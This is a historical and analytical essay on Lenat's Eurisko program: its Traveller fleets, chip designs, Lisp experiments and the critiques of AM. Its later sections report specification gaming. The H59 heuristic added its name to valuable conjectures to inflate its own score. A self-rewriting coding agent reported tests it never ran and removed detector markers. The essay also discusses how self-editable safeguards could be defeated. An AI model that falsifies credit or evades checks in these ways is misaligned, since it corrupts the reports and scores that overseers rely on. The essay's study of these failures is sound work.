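| Ships that nobody could hit | a roll of 12 always hits fighters |
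| Single weak batteries that absorbed hits | a hit destroys a turret battery outright |
| Unlimited missiles | launchers run out and need magazines |
| Drop tanks | special tugs must carry them |

Lenat confirms that the ban on repairs took effect. It is unclear how much of the rest the organizers adopted, and drop tanks seem to have remained legal until 1983.

Many of Eurisko's best designs were now illegal or pointless, but Lenat says that most of its general rules about the game still held. Using the nearly extreme rule, Eurisko quickly designed a ship with practically no defence and great firepower. Most of the ships in the 1981 fleet had been slow and heavily armoured, but most were now very fast and had no armour. They still had no large weapons, even at the new prices, and experienced players jeered at them as they had at the first fleet. The opponent in the final resigned before a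 shot was fired because of the ships with great firepower, as had happened earlier with the lifeboats.

The new rules also made it useful for a damaged ship to fire on itself and sink. A damaged ship lost agility, which reduced the whole fleet's agility until the ship was gone. Retellings that confuse the two years attribute this tactic to the slow fleet of 1981, for which agility hardly mattered. Pete speculates that in 1982 the more agile fleet could choose the fighting range. He has found no listing of Eurisko's 1982 fleet, and the hobby blog *Note to Self* (2025) reports finding none either. Nearly everything known about that fleet comes from a few sentences in Lenat's papers.

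When Lenat finished his paper on Eurisko in the summer of 1982, he was looking forward to a third tournament. Two years later, he told Johnson that the organizers had been very unhappy and had "basically asked us not to compete again". They said they would discontinue the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983, so he did not enter. Some players later believed the organizers had banned him, but Lenat described it as a request.

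### Whether other players found the same designs

Lenat wrote that his first victory made Eurisko the top-ranked player in the United States. Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*, quoted in the 1995 discussion, refers to the national champion. According to *Note to Self*, the game had three national tournaments in 1981. Martin Misciagna won the one in New Jersey and Mike Moline won the one in Wisconsin, and there was no play-off between the winners.

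Lenat reports that the runner-up had a fleet similar to Eurisko's, "though not so extreme". That player had arrived at thick armour, low agility and few large guns without Eurisko, and would presumably have beaten the conventional fleets too. Housman's draft suggests that others had done the same. He writes that the winners of the 1981 tournaments were the "Rocks", with nuclear missiles as the best weapon, and not the wedge-shaped warships many people had expected. He also complains that designers were buying single batteries only to absorb hits, as Lenat's fleet did.

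*Note to Self* partly disagrees, saying that people regarded the winning fleets in New Jersey and Wisconsin as conventional. Housman is the better witness, since he wrote within months of the events and was running tournaments himself. But he names no players or fleets, and some of his complaints may be about Lenat's fleets. For instance, his remarks on ships that are impossible to hit could refer to the Wasps or to a problem that many players had met.

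A person who studied the tables closely could therefore have come up with the armoured missile ship. One reader of *Note to Self* recalls working through the same tables with a programmable calculator. A commenter in *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* concludes that Lenat probably won the tournament himself and used Eurisko to run simulations that would have been tedious by hand. The simulations still gave him a considerable advantage. Most entrants, like the game's designers, had stayed with twenty large ships, and even the runner-up had neither a lifeboat nor a way to counter one.

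Lenat described Eurisko's discoveries as loopholes, which arose where the game's rules interacted in ways the designers had not foreseen. He did not claim that the program had learned anything about real warfare. Other players started from designs that would have made sense in reality, and he thought Eurisko's lack of common sense had helped it consider other designs.

The second tournament would be a better test of what Eurisko had learned, because the rules had changed and everyone had a year to study the first fleet. If general rules from 1981 quickly led to a good design under the new conditions, they were more useful than a list of loopholes. But the "nearly extreme" rule fits a fleet with almost no armour as well as one with almost the maximum, so it cannot by itself have determined the choice between them. Lenat does not say how many battles Eurisko simulated under the new rules, or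 how much of the 1982 design was his own.

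## Eurisko in circuit design, programming and other fields

Lenat claimed that general rules could guide discovery in unrelated fields, but Eurisko's success at one war game might only have meant that it suited that game. By 1982 he had also tried the program on three-dimensional computer chips, Lisp programming, elementary mathematics, simulated evolution and Go. He thought only fleet design for the war game and chip design had yielded both valuable designs and useful new heuristics. The chip work took more than ten thousand hours of computing, roughly ten times as much as the fleets.

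### Chips with several layers

An ordinary chip had one layer of transistors. James Gibbons, an electrical engineer at Stanford, was working on chips with more than one. He covered a finished chip with a thin film of silicon, melted and recrystallised the film with a laser, built new transistors in it, and repeated the process. Few designs were worth making this way, and nobody yet had good rules of thumb for finding them.

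In July 1981 Gibbons and Lenat began to consider using Eurisko for the search, together with William Sutherland, who knew both electronics and artificial intelligence. Their paper, *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures*, describes the three experiments they carried out over six months of part-time work.

In the first, Eurisko put regions of silicon in contact, applied electric fields and worked out how charge would move. Some regions were n-doped, with an added impurity that made them carry current as electrons. Others were p-doped and carried it as holes, the gaps where electrons are missing. Eurisko soon produced several standard devices, including the diode and the most common kind of transistor. This was weak evidence of discovery, because the team had chosen the vocabulary with those devices in mind and had explored much of this level by hand. To find new devices there, Eurisko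 would have needed many more equations, and rules for when to use them.

Lenat recalls that Gibbons quickly judged this level too low and that they moved up to conduction paths, which show only what connects to what. The joint article adds that pure connection diagrams proved too abstract, since most of the efficient ones were impossible to build, so the team settled on an intermediate level.

In this version a device was a block of equal tiles. Each tile was n-doped, p-doped, metal, insulator or channel, which is nearly pure silicon that can carry either kind of current. Two rules described the basic switches, or gates:

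```
n - channel - n, with metal above or below the channel:
    current can pass between the n tiles when the metal is high

p - channel - p, with metal above or below the channel:
    current can pass between the p tiles when the metal is low
```

High and low voltages stand for 1 and 0. If Eurisko found an interesting arrangement of tiles, Gibbons would look for a way to make it.

Eurisko then repeated the following steps:

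1. It made a new device, usually by pushing two known ones together.
2. It found which tiles had a permanent electrical connection.
3. It found the gates, ignoring any that joined tiles already connected.
4. It worked out which tiles could serve as inputs and outputs, and simulated every combination of high and low inputs.
5. It tried to describe the resulting behaviour in terms of functions it already had, such as AND, a memory cell or squaring a number.
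6. It rated the device. A device scored well if, for example, it did the work of a known one in less space, or of two known ones in much less than their combined space.

The list of known functions in step 5 included those from Eurisko's other fields. In principle, a circuit could have behaved like an operation in a Traveller battle, but this never happened.

### Searching without heuristics

In the second experiment, Eurisko combined tiles blindly, producing a new block of 3 × 3 × 3 tiles every 0.9 seconds. After thousands of hours on several machines, the team concluded that fewer than one device in a billion was good. They cannot have measured this rate directly, because even 10,000 hours at that speed would produce only 40 million devices.

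In the blind search, Eurisko reported a very compact flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit. The team could not see why it should work until they built a model from coloured ceramic shower tiles. The design came from a fault Eurisko had introduced earlier while editing its own code. The edit had damaged the check for the edges of the block, so Eurisko treated the right-hand edge as joined upside down to the left-hand edge.

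The flip-flop would work on a Möbius strip, which is a strip joined to itself with a half-twist. It also needed far fewer regions than a standard memory cell. But Lenat and colleagues judged that it would cost too much to mass-produce, and they do not report building one.

### Six useful devices out of twelve

For the third experiment the team gave Eurisko about a hundred heuristics, including general ones from its other fields. One of them recommended making a valuable structure more symmetric. Six of the first twelve devices it suggested turned out to be valuable:

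1. A gate with n tiles and metal both above and below the channel. Current can pass if either metal is high, so the device computes OR.
2. The same gate with p tiles. Current can pass unless both metals are high, so it computes NAND.
3. One piece of metal between two channels, controlling both.
4. The same arrangement with p tiles above and n tiles below, which makes an inverter, a circuit that turns high into low and low into high.
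5. One piece of metal over a single channel, with n tiles on two opposite sides and p tiles on the other two.
6. The fifth device with a second piece of metal underneath.

The last of these, the twelfth suggestion, was the best. The team called it the JMOS cross, and it combines the first two devices around a single channel:

| Upper metal | Lower metal | Current between n tiles (OR) | Current between p tiles (NAND) |
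|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | no | yes |
| low | high | yes | yes |
| high | low | yes | yes |
| high | high | yes | no |

In the two middle rows, electrons and holes cross inside the same thin channel. One cross needs seven tiles: two metal, two n-doped, two p-doped and the channel. Neighbouring crosses can share tiles, so each cross in a large stack needs only about one tile of each kind. NAND alone is enough to build any other logical function. Lenat and colleagues found it very unintuitive that such a simple device could do so much.

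Gibbons had already come up with the fourth device independently, and he and a colleague had published a working version in 1980. The language of tiles already allowed metal to control a channel above or below it, so reaching his design required little more. In his companion paper on theory formation, Lenat also credits a different heuristic, the one behind f(x, x), because a single piece of metal serves two gates. Either rule could have produced the device, but the symmetry rule's record looks less impressive if the f(x, x) rule deserves some of the credit.

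Gibbons made the cross in his laboratory in April 1982. It is the only new Eurisko design that the team reports making. They give no measurements of its speed or power and describe no complete chip built from crosses, although Eurisko used the cross as a building block in later designs. Lenat describes the first of these designs as extremely small and fast but hard to fabricate. Almost all of Eurisko's circuits also broke several of the standard spacing rules, which he considered stricter than necessary.

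### How much the heuristics helped

The heuristics made Eurisko much slower. It now took about 30 seconds to produce a device, so the gain depends on how many more of the devices were good. The published figures differ widely:

| Search | Reported yield | Time per device | Time per good device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | less than 1 in a billion | 0.9 seconds | more than 28 years |
| Blind | 1 in 10,000 | 0.9 seconds | 2.5 hours |
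| With heuristics | 1 in 10 | 30 seconds | 5 minutes |
| With heuristics (probably) | 1 in 500 | 30 seconds | about 4 hours |

The first three yields come from the joint article, which gives both figures for blind search without explaining the difference. The last comes from Lenat's 1983 paper, where he says that about one in 500 "plausible candidates" is an interesting device. If 1 in 10 describes the early successes and 1 in 500 the longer run, the rate fell sharply once Eurisko had made the obvious symmetric changes, as had happened with AM.

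Heuristics look far better than blind search on most pairings of these figures, but guided search at 1 in 500 would be slower than blind search at 1 in 10,000. The standards for a good device may also have differed. The strongest evidence for the heuristics is therefore the cross, which Eurisko reached in twelve steps and Gibbons could make.

The project also produced a few design rules. One was to run wires north to south in every second metal layer and east to west in the others, much as circuit board designers already did. Lenat does not say whether Eurisko or the team came up with these rules. It is also unclear who created a new slot called IfSimulating. Lenat and colleagues say that Eurisko created it because many rules contained the same test, but Lenat's 1983 paper lists it among the units his group wrote by hand for Traveller.

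### Did the symmetry rule help design the fleets?

The dates rule out the claim that a rule favouring symmetry, learned in circuit design, later helped Eurisko design its 1981 Traveller fleet. If the claim were true of a later fleet, it would be a good example of a rule from one field helping in another.

Greiner's draft overview, in a file dated March 1981, mentions circuit design in an imaginary conversation in which Eurisko replies that it knows nothing about the subject. The earliest circuit units in the joint article date from 19 July, after Lenat won the first tournament on the July 4 weekend. Lenat made them by copying units for ships. He made the set of all devices from the set of all ships, and about three minutes later, at Eurisko's suggestion, he made the typical device from the typical ship.

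The dated units document a transfer from fleets to circuits. Lenat and colleagues also list the symmetry rule among the general strategies that Eurisko had accumulated in other fields, but they do not say which field it came from.

The rule could still have helped with later fleets, but Lenat does not mention symmetry when discussing them. In February 1982 he won a regional tournament with large, undefended ships that carried huge weapons, and that July he entered the national tournament. He credits the nearly extreme rule in both cases.

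### EQ, EQUAL and damage to Lisp

Lenat had hoped to give Eurisko a unit for every function it used, so that it could study and improve its own code. He made units for 200 common Interlisp functions and about half of Eurisko's own.

They included two tests for sameness. EQ tests whether two things are the same object in the computer's memory, while EQUAL tests whether they have the same contents. Two separate copies of the list (A B) are EQUAL but not EQ. Lenat recorded no connection between the tests, but Eurisko collected examples of each and correctly conjectured that EQ was a special case of EQUAL.

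One heuristic then suggested trying the quicker test first:

```
(OR (EQ x y) (EQUAL x y))
```

To Lenat's surprise, this was faster than EQUAL alone. A small bug in Interlisp-D, the Lisp system on his Xerox computers, made EQUAL much slower than EQ when both inputs were the same object. Interlisp-D's developers fixed the bug at once. The discovery concerned a system other people used, and anyone could check it by timing the two versions.

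Eurisko then tried replacing each of the two tests with the other in its own code. Lenat had chosen between them with some care, so most replacements of EQUAL by EQ caused errors and most replacements of EQ by EQUAL achieved nothing, but a few changes were improvements. Johnson reports only that Eurisko made parts of itself more efficient, and omits the many failures. Lenat does not say how many improvements there were or how much time they saved.

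The program also formed a new rule, "If you can use EQ instead of EQUAL, do it to save time". The advice is sound, but the rule doesn't help with the hard part, which is knowing when EQ can replace EQUAL.

Next, Eurisko defined the things that can be EQUAL without being EQ, and then everything else, which was what Lisp programmers call atoms, the basic symbols from which they build lists. It then began experimenting on atoms. The Lisp function CDR returns a list without its first element, but an atom has no such remainder. Eurisko overwrote whatever was stored in that place and damaged the Lisp system it was running in. Lenat joked that, like humankind, "once EURISKO discovered atoms it was able to destroy its environment". He found it hard to stop Eurisko from doing this again.

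Eurisko had similar trouble with two functions that join lists. APPEND copies the first list before adding the second to it, while NCONC saves time by changing the first list itself. Any other part of the program still using that list then gets the extra elements too. From NCONC and EQ, Eurisko formed a class of functions that were fast but dangerous, and Lenat thought this concept was useful for any Interlisp programmer.

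Eurisko also learned a rule from its errors with AND. It often tried to generalize a test by deleting one of the conditions that AND joined. This works for "x is odd and x is a perfect square", where either condition makes sense alone. It can fail for "x is a list and the first element of x is a number", because the second condition may cause an error if x is not a list. Eurisko's new rule was to delete conditions only when their order did not matter. The Möbius flip-flop had come from this mistake. According to the companion paper, Eurisko had deleted the conditions that checked whether a position lay inside the block and kept the one that checked the position's neighbours.

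### Five hundred hours of mathematics

In mathematics, Eurisko started from the same set theory as AM and repeated many of AM's results. Lenat later added number theory, mostly by tidying up concepts that Eurisko had found. For example, he replaced a correct but slow method of factoring numbers with a fast one.

Eurisko started with about 200 mathematical concepts, ran for 500 hours and considered another thousand. It rated 200 of the new concepts as interesting, and people who inspected them agreed. These included 11 valuable heuristics, or about one every 45 hours, and 7 useful kinds of slot.

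Lenat quotes only one of the 11 rules: if a program will use an inverse function even once, it is usually worth looking for a fast way to compute it. Eurisko derived this rule from multiplication, which is fast, and its inverse, which lists all the ways to factor a number and is slow. The rule is useful and would have suited AM, which had needed its user to supply faster procedures for such inverses. But it concerns computing, and Eurisko did not find the powerful new mathematical rules it was meant to produce.

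Eurisko had much better rules and far more time than AM, but its mathematics did not go much further. AM had made nearly 200 new concepts in about an hour, and Lenat considered more than half of them acceptable. The comparison is rough because the computers and standards differed, and because Eurisko's attempts to make new heuristics and slots were slow.

### Simulated evolution and Go

In a simulation of evolution, organisms competed and the fittest produced offspring with mutations. Eurisko looked for traits that tended to change together in improved animals, and made rules that mutating one should raise the chance of mutating the other. For example, weaker defence in combat tended to occur with greater sensitivity to nearby predators. With these rules, a single generation could produce an animal with thicker, whiter fur, more fat and smaller ears.

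Lenat reports that evolution hardly progressed when mutation was random but went quickly with the rules. He gives no figures, but a simple example shows why the difference could be large. Suppose four changes are useful only together, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of occurring in a given birth. All four occur together once in 100 million births. If the first change raises the chance of each of the others to 1 in 2, all four occur together once in 800 births. This works only if the program has already seen which changes go together. Lenat did not know whether anything similar happens in nature.

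Lenat gave Eurisko general strategies for playing Go, such as the feint and the trap. He had taken them from chess and bridge without knowing the rules of Go. Eurisko found specialized versions of them for Go, but it never played very well. The strategies carried over at least partly to the new game, but these results show little about how much they helped.

### Lenat's criteria for a suitable field

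From these trials Lenat drew up conditions for a field in which such a program could make discoveries:

- People should have explored the field as little as possible.
- The program must be able to test its ideas itself, usually in a simulation.
- There should be too many possibilities for any person to search by hand, but good ones must not be too rare for heuristics to find.
- There should be many useful heuristics and no algorithm that does the whole job.

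Lenat also required a suitable notation. These conditions exclude some fields. Life on other planets, for example, is almost unexplored, but a program cannot experiment on it. A program also cannot learn more from a simulation than the simulation's builders put in. If it experiments in a simulation of Newton's physics, it may find Newton's laws but cannot find Einstein's.

Lenat admitted that his argument about notation was circular, and the same problem affects the whole list of conditions. With several to choose from, he could usually find one that was not met in a field where the results were disappointing. The conditions fit the fleets and the chips well, and the first one accounts for the weak results in mathematics. They fit Lisp less well. It was a young language with endless possibilities, and Eurisko could test any change by running it, yet most changes to existing programs caused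 errors. Lenat attributed this failure to the notation.

The first condition also makes success easier. A simple idea in number theory is almost certainly old, but an equally simple idea about layered chips may be an invention. When the condition holds, more of the results should therefore be new, even if the program reasons no better.

The third is hard to apply in advance. Lenat wrote that chip design would be unsuitable if good devices turned up once in a billion tries, and would not need artificial intelligence if they turned up once in five. But his team had put the rate for blind search below one in a billion, and half of the symmetry rule's first dozen suggestions were valuable. Good devices could therefore be too rare or too common in the same field, depending on the heuristics, and the team learned the rates only by running the search.

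Lenat made one real prediction from the list. In 1982 he wrote that chip design met the conditions best, and he chose to concentrate on it. In 1984 Johnson still described Traveller as Eurisko's most profitable success, and the only circuit he mentioned was the memory cell on a Möbius strip.

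## Rules that earned credit without being useful

Lenat treated heuristics as one of Eurisko's fields of study, alongside fleets and circuits. Eurisko could test a fleet in a simulated battle, but it had to judge a heuristic by the discoveries it led to, so it needed to record which heuristic had led to each discovery. In his 1983 paper, Lenat reports that one heuristic used these records to get almost the highest score possible.

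H59 was one of the first heuristics that Eurisko made for itself, and its Worth quickly rose to 999. Lenat's group was excited but could not see what was so good about it. They monitored the rule and eventually found that whenever Eurisko made a new conjecture with a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the conjecture's list of discoverers.

Lenat tells the story in a single paragraph. He does not print the rule, date the episode, explain how Eurisko created H59 or list any of the conjectures it added its name to. Johnson's similar account from a year later is not independent evidence, because he had interviewed Lenat.

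### How a name turned into Worth

Lenat did not publish the formula that passed credit from a discovery to its discoverers. A simple version is enough to show why H59 did so well:

```
Illustrative numbers, not Eurisko's own

every rule starts with a Worth of 500
every conjecture has a Worth of 800
each rule named as a discoverer gains 5% of 800 = 40
```

| Conjecture | Rule that found it | Worth of A | Worth of B | Worth of C | Worth of H59 |
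|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 1 | A | 540 | 500 | 500 | 540 |
| 2 | B | 540 | 540 | 500 | 580 |
| 3 | C | 540 | 540 | 540 | 620 |
| 4 | A | 580 | 540 | 540 | 660 |

After twelve conjectures, H59 would be at 980. If A, B and C had found four each, they would all be at 660, because H59 gains from every success in the program and the other rules gain only from their own. H59 added its name without removing any others, so in this version the rules that made the discoveries would have lost no credit that could have exposed it. It also added its name only to conjectures that already had a high Worth, so it received no blame for bad ones.

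Lenat's (1981) log of a Eurisko run on 20 March 1981 shows part of how the program assigned credit. When a rule proposes a task, the task carries an entry called CreditTo with the rule's name. Task 2, for example, is to find examples of perfect squares, and the credit goes to H7. The log also includes some of the code of another rule, H1. One line of that code writes the CreditTo entry, with the name "H1" spelled out in it. At least in this case, Eurisko relied on a rule to report its own contribution.

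A high Worth brought practical advantages. H1's code sets the priority of a task it proposes to the average of two Worths, its own and that of the concept the task is about. Four tasks proposed by the rule H4 fit the same formula:

| Worth of the new unit | Priority of the task to find examples of it | Average of the unit's Worth and 700 |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 363 | 363 |
| 272 | 486 | 486 |
| 283 | 492 | 491.5 |
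| 300 | 500 | 500 |

The constant 700 is presumably the Worth of H4. With a Worth of 999, the rule would have added about 150 points to the priority of each task. According to the 1983 paper, Eurisko also preferred to run the rule with the higher Worth, other things being equal. An undeserved Worth of 999 could therefore distort what Eurisko did next, although Lenat does not say how much time H59 wasted.

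H1 also set the Worth of its own conjectures:

```
Worth of conjecture = average of
    (a) a score for the evidence
    (b) the average of the rule's Worth and the concept's Worth
```

The rule's own Worth thus makes up a quarter of the result. If it rose from 700 to 999, the same conjecture on the same evidence would rate about 75 points higher. If valuable conjectures then raised the Worth of the rules that produced them, a rule's high Worth could lead to a still higher one, even if the rule never falsely recorded itself as the source of anything.

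Lenat does not explain where H59 came from, but the log records Eurisko making the kind of edit that could have produced it. H1 is a rule for making narrower versions of any action that has a few very good results and many bad ones. Eurisko found that H1 itself fitted this description and made variants of it, each time changing something in a randomly chosen slot. In the third variant, it replaced the name H1 with H1-2 in the code that rates conjectures, so the variant's conjectures took part of their Worth from a different rule. A similar substitution in code that records a discoverer could have made it record the wrong name.

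Eurisko changed scores as freely as names. It made two new versions of the slot for abbreviations by changing only the slot's own Worth score, from 300 to 26 in one and to 283 in the other. These edits lowered the scores, but they show that a rule could overwrite a Worth like any other slot entry.

### Safeguards that the rules could edit

Lenat writes that this kind of trick was particularly difficult to prevent. The rules "had full access to EURISKO'S code", which would have included any safeguard his group added.

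Suppose the group had written a check that looked up which rules had run during a task and removed all other names. The check would have been a piece of Lisp or a unit, like H1, so a random edit could have removed one of its conditions. Most such edits would only have caused errors. But an edit that let false names through would have raised the Worth of the rules that added their names falsely, and Eurisko would then have favoured those rules. This could have happened without any rule being written to defeat the check. A second check on the first would have had the same weakness.

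The group finally settled on a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify. Lenat does not list what it contained or report whether any later rule bypassed it.

Protecting the code that calculated credit would not have stopped H59. By Lenat's description, the rule did not need to change any code. It put a name in a slot, which rules routinely did for legitimate reasons. The protected layer would also have had to control those entries, for instance by recording which rule was running and using that record to fill in the discoverer. Even then, H1 could still have counted its own Worth when it rated a conjecture. Preventing that would have required the layer to rate conjectures too, and each such addition would have left Eurisko with less of itself to experiment on.

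The protected layer was a retreat from the plan to let Eurisko improve its own control code, but the practical loss was probably small because every such attempt had ended in bugs.

### The rule against machine-made rules

After H59, Lenat describes a bug he calls "even stranger". As part of what he describes as a daring but ill-advised experiment, Eurisko produced a heuristic for eliminating all machine-made heuristics on the grounds that they were terrible. The new heuristic was itself machine-made, and the problem ended when Eurisko happened to pick it as one of the first to eliminate.

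This was luck. If Eurisko had started with 21 machine-made rules and deleted them in random order, it would have lost an average of ten others before reaching the one responsible. Lenat does not say how many it actually lost, or whether he restored them.

The rule had some basis, since for years nearly all the heuristics that Eurisko made were useless or worse. But it was wrong to judge rules by their origin when Eurisko had records of what each had done. The March log includes part of a more careful rule, summarized as "Kill a concept that leads to lots of garbage". After a task that has created new units, this rule looks for creators with a long enough record whose products have never been useful. It deletes such a creator only if its Worth is 175 or less. It first runs a set of hindsight rules on the creator, apparently so that Eurisko can learn from the failure, as it did when it deleted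 H12′.

Deletion was therefore a normal part of Eurisko's work. A protected layer that guarded only the scoring would not have stopped the mass deletion, because the rule that caused it did not tamper with any score. The ordinary clean-up would not have removed H59, whose Worth was far above 175.

### Rules that set themselves off

Johnson mentions another fault, which Lenat's paper does not describe. Sometimes a mutated heuristic did little except cause itself to run again, and Eurisko went into an endless loop. Johnson gives no example, but a rule that makes a variant of every new unit would have this effect, because it would act on its own first variant, then on the variant of that, and so on.

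The March log contains a milder case. Once Eurisko had applied H1 to itself, it spent 43 tasks in a row, from task 17 to task 59, on the consequences:

- It made five variants of H1. One differed from the original only in the wording of its abbreviation, and another only in a number in its printing command.
- It tried to make new versions of several slots, on the grounds that these might have helped it to vary H1 better.
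- It looked twice for applications of each of the five variants, and the log reports none.

Eurisko then moved on to other rules. This was more than a third of the 118 tasks it started before Lenat first interrupted the run. Eurisko could use its timing records to detect a procedure that ran too long, but they would be less help against a loop spread over many tasks that each finished on time.

Johnson does not say the looping rules had a high Worth. They wasted time, but H59 also corrupted the measure Eurisko used to decide which rules to spend time on.

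### Looking for H59 in the surviving files

H59 does not appear in those first 118 tasks. The rules named there are H1 to H12, HAvoid, and the five variants, which Eurisko named H1-1 to H1-5. A machine-made rule with a plain number like H59 does not fit this scheme, so either the scheme changed later or Lenat renumbered the rule.

If Lenat numbered his rules in order, H59 probably arose in the spring of 1981. It would be slightly older than H61, H62 and H63, the three heuristics his group wrote for Traveller, and the two Traveller units he prints in full date from 4 June 1981.

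White_Flame does not mention H59 in the account of finding Eurisko's source code. The rule's absence from that code would not disprove the story, since source files contain the rules a program starts with and Eurisko made H59 during a run. The rule would survive only if Lenat had saved the program's state, or a log, at the right time. Rerunning the recovered program is unlikely to reproduce H59 exactly, because Eurisko chose many of its edits at random, but it could show whether rules of this kind arise.

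The log makes Lenat's account plausible. It shows that a rule could assign credit to itself, that random edits could swap the names of rules, and that nothing prevented a rule's code from accessing the scores. But his account is still the only evidence that a particular rule reached 999 in this way.

### How H59 became a standard example

More than thirty years later, AI safety researchers began to collect cases like this one. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, combined several existing collections into a master list, introduced in her post *Specification gaming examples in AI*. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. H59 fits this definition well, because it met the specification by having a high Worth but was not a useful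 heuristic, which was the intended outcome.

A copy of the list from April 2024, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has an entry called "Eurisko - authorship". It cites Johnson's article and not Lenat's paper, and it credits Catherine Olsson and Stuart Armstrong, who had passed the example on. The story changed a little on the way, and it differs again in the entry on Eurisko at LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI and rationality:

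| Account | What added its name | Where it added its name |
|---|---|---|
| Lenat | a heuristic | new conjectures of high Worth, as one of the discoverers |
| Johnson | a heuristic | the concepts with the highest Worth, as creator |
| *Specification Gaming Examples* | a "game-playing agent" | "high-value items", as author |
| LessWrong | a heuristic | other useful heuristics, as creator |

Johnson's version is close to Lenat's, but in Johnson's the rule searches the pool of new concepts, while in Lenat's it acts whenever Eurisko makes a good conjecture. The wording in Krakovna's list is more misleading because it suggests a player that cheated to score points in a game. H59 was a single rule inside the program, the points were its Worth, and neither early account connects the episode with a game. LessWrong connects it with the Traveller runs and also says that the false credit caused Eurisko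 to use the rule more often. This is likely, given the preference for rules of high Worth, but Lenat does not report it.

The list has a second entry, "Eurisko - fleet", about loopholes in the Traveller rules. Its example is a very large number of "stationary and defenseless ships". No fleet of Lenat's matches this, since most of his ships were heavily armoured in 1981 and very fast in 1982. The phrase may go back to Johnson, who calls the ships of the first fleet "sitting ducks", although he also says their armour made them clumsy.

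It is also doubtful that the fleets belong on the list. Lenat entered the tournament to win it, and he wrote that finding loopholes was "not in itself bad". The program did what he wanted, though its fleets went against what the game's designers intended. Krakovna's 2018 post describes solutions that fail "according to the human designer's intent", so whether the fleets qualify depends on which designer is meant. H59 is a clearer case because Lenat designed both the program and its scoring, and the rule was useless to him.

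The tournament's organizers could ban a fleet design after seeing it, because no fleet could rewrite the rulebook. Lenat would have had to write a ban into Eurisko itself, where the program's own rules could change it.

### Two recent comparisons

The same problem has since appeared in programs that edit their own code. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent, built on a language model, that repeatedly rewrites its own software. The system tests each new version and keeps an archive of versions to build on. Some versions reported running tests on their code that they had not run. The researchers tried to reduce these false reports by scoring the agent on them. Their detector relied on markers in the agent's output that showed when it had really used a tool. The agent sometimes removed the markers, against its instructions, and the detector then wrongly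 reported success.

H59 added a false entry to a record, and the coding agent removed the traces that would have exposed its false reports. Locking the scoring code would not have been enough in either case, because the program could change the information the code relied on. The evidence for the recent case is much better because the researchers kept the altered versions and could trace what had changed.

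Neither case explains when such behaviour will spread. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) proposes a mathematical framework for this question in reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that succeed in many settings, such as seeking the reward itself. H59 had a similar advantage because it could earn credit in any field where another rule made a good conjecture, while a heuristic about armour could earn credit only when Eurisko was designing ships. The comparison is loose because Eurisko scored each rule separately, while reinforcement learning adjusts one model as a whole.

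## The dispute over what the programs did unaided

Lenat's group worked out what H59 was doing only by watching it run. People supervised and helped AM and Eurisko in many other ways, so it is hard to say how much the programs achieved alone. Lenat (1983), in his companion paper on theory formation, arranged learning programs by "degree of human guidance or forethought", from rote learning to independent theory formation, and presented AM as an experiment in the latter. Two British researchers, Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna, argued that his publications did not explain AM clearly enough for anyone to judge what had made it work.

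### Ritchie and Hanna's critique

In *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology*, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) accepted that AM's performance was impressive but objected that its techniques were "somewhat obscure", which made AM a poor base for further research. They saw AM as an example of a wider problem in artificial intelligence, where researchers often built impressive-looking programs without stating the theory behind them.

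Lenat had seen a version of the article by October 1982, when he drafted a reply. In the draft he strongly agreed with its moral, called six pages of it "exactly right", and just wished Ritchie and Hanna had dissected someone else's program. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* printed the critique in August 1984, followed directly by a sharper reply from Lenat and Brown. They dismissed some of the complaints as misreadings and admitted that others were, "annoyingly", genuine inconsistencies in the thesis. Ritchie and Hanna may have revised their text between Lenat's draft and publication.

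One complaint concerned the control structure, the part of AM that decided what to run and when. The thesis describes a simple loop in which AM takes the top task, gathers the relevant rules and runs them. Some rules in its appendix don't fit this loop. A few, for example, have conditions of the form "After trying to...", and Ritchie and Hanna asked how a rule could test what other rules had tried. They also could not tell how AM handled its Suggest rules, which proposed new tasks. Lenat had credited AM's success to its heuristics, but if the real loop was more elaborate than the one he described, it might have contributed to that success.

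Lenat's draft gives the missing details. AM ran the gathered rules in order, then ran them all again. It kept a detailed trace of each task, so a rule could check whether the others had found anything. The Suggest rules were in one long list, and AM ran all of them whenever the top task's priority fell below a slowly changing threshold. Ritchie and Hanna had also proposed treating the rules that judged interest as rules for filling in the Worth slot. Lenat agreed this would have been better and wished he had thought of it.

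He insisted, however, that the loop was as simple as the thesis said and that the complexity lay in the rules. He pointed out that AM's habit of staying on one topic, which Ritchie and Hanna had noticed in a comment on rule 144, came from a single rule. This answers the suspicion about the loop, but if AM's power lay in its rules, the thesis had failed to describe the part that mattered most.

The number of rules was also misleading. The thesis lists some 243, and its readers would have imagined independent rules that someone could add, remove or reuse one by one. But Lenat's draft says that AM had about 150 at the level of Lisp code. Three listed rules for finding examples might share one large piece of code. The average piece of code held 1.6 of the listed rules, and some held many more. Lenat wrote that researchers had since come to understand why they should keep rules separate in the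 code, partly through AM and partly through other programs of the time, such as MYCIN, which gave medical advice.

Lenat and Brown explain that AM also changed in small ways every day while Lenat was writing the thesis, mainly because the Interlisp of 1975 left so little room for lists. He repeatedly reorganised the records to save a few hundred memory cells, and the thesis contradicts itself about whether slots had slots of their own. *Evaluating AM*, a draft chapter dated June 1976, counts about a hundred new concepts, fifty of them acceptable and a dozen significant. The finished thesis roughly doubles all three figures.

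### Undefined terms, "hacks" and the missing code

The thesis gives most of its rules in English, and many depend on words it does not define. Under rule 75, a constructive existence conjecture is interesting if it is "frequently used". Another rule lets AM forget a concept when space is running out, if AM has not referred to the concept for a long time, it takes up a lot of space, and no important conjecture mentions it. In the Lisp code, each of these conditions must have been a definite test, often with a number in it. Two programs could follow the same English rule, one with a threshold of ten uses and the other with a threshold of a thousand, and make different discoveries.

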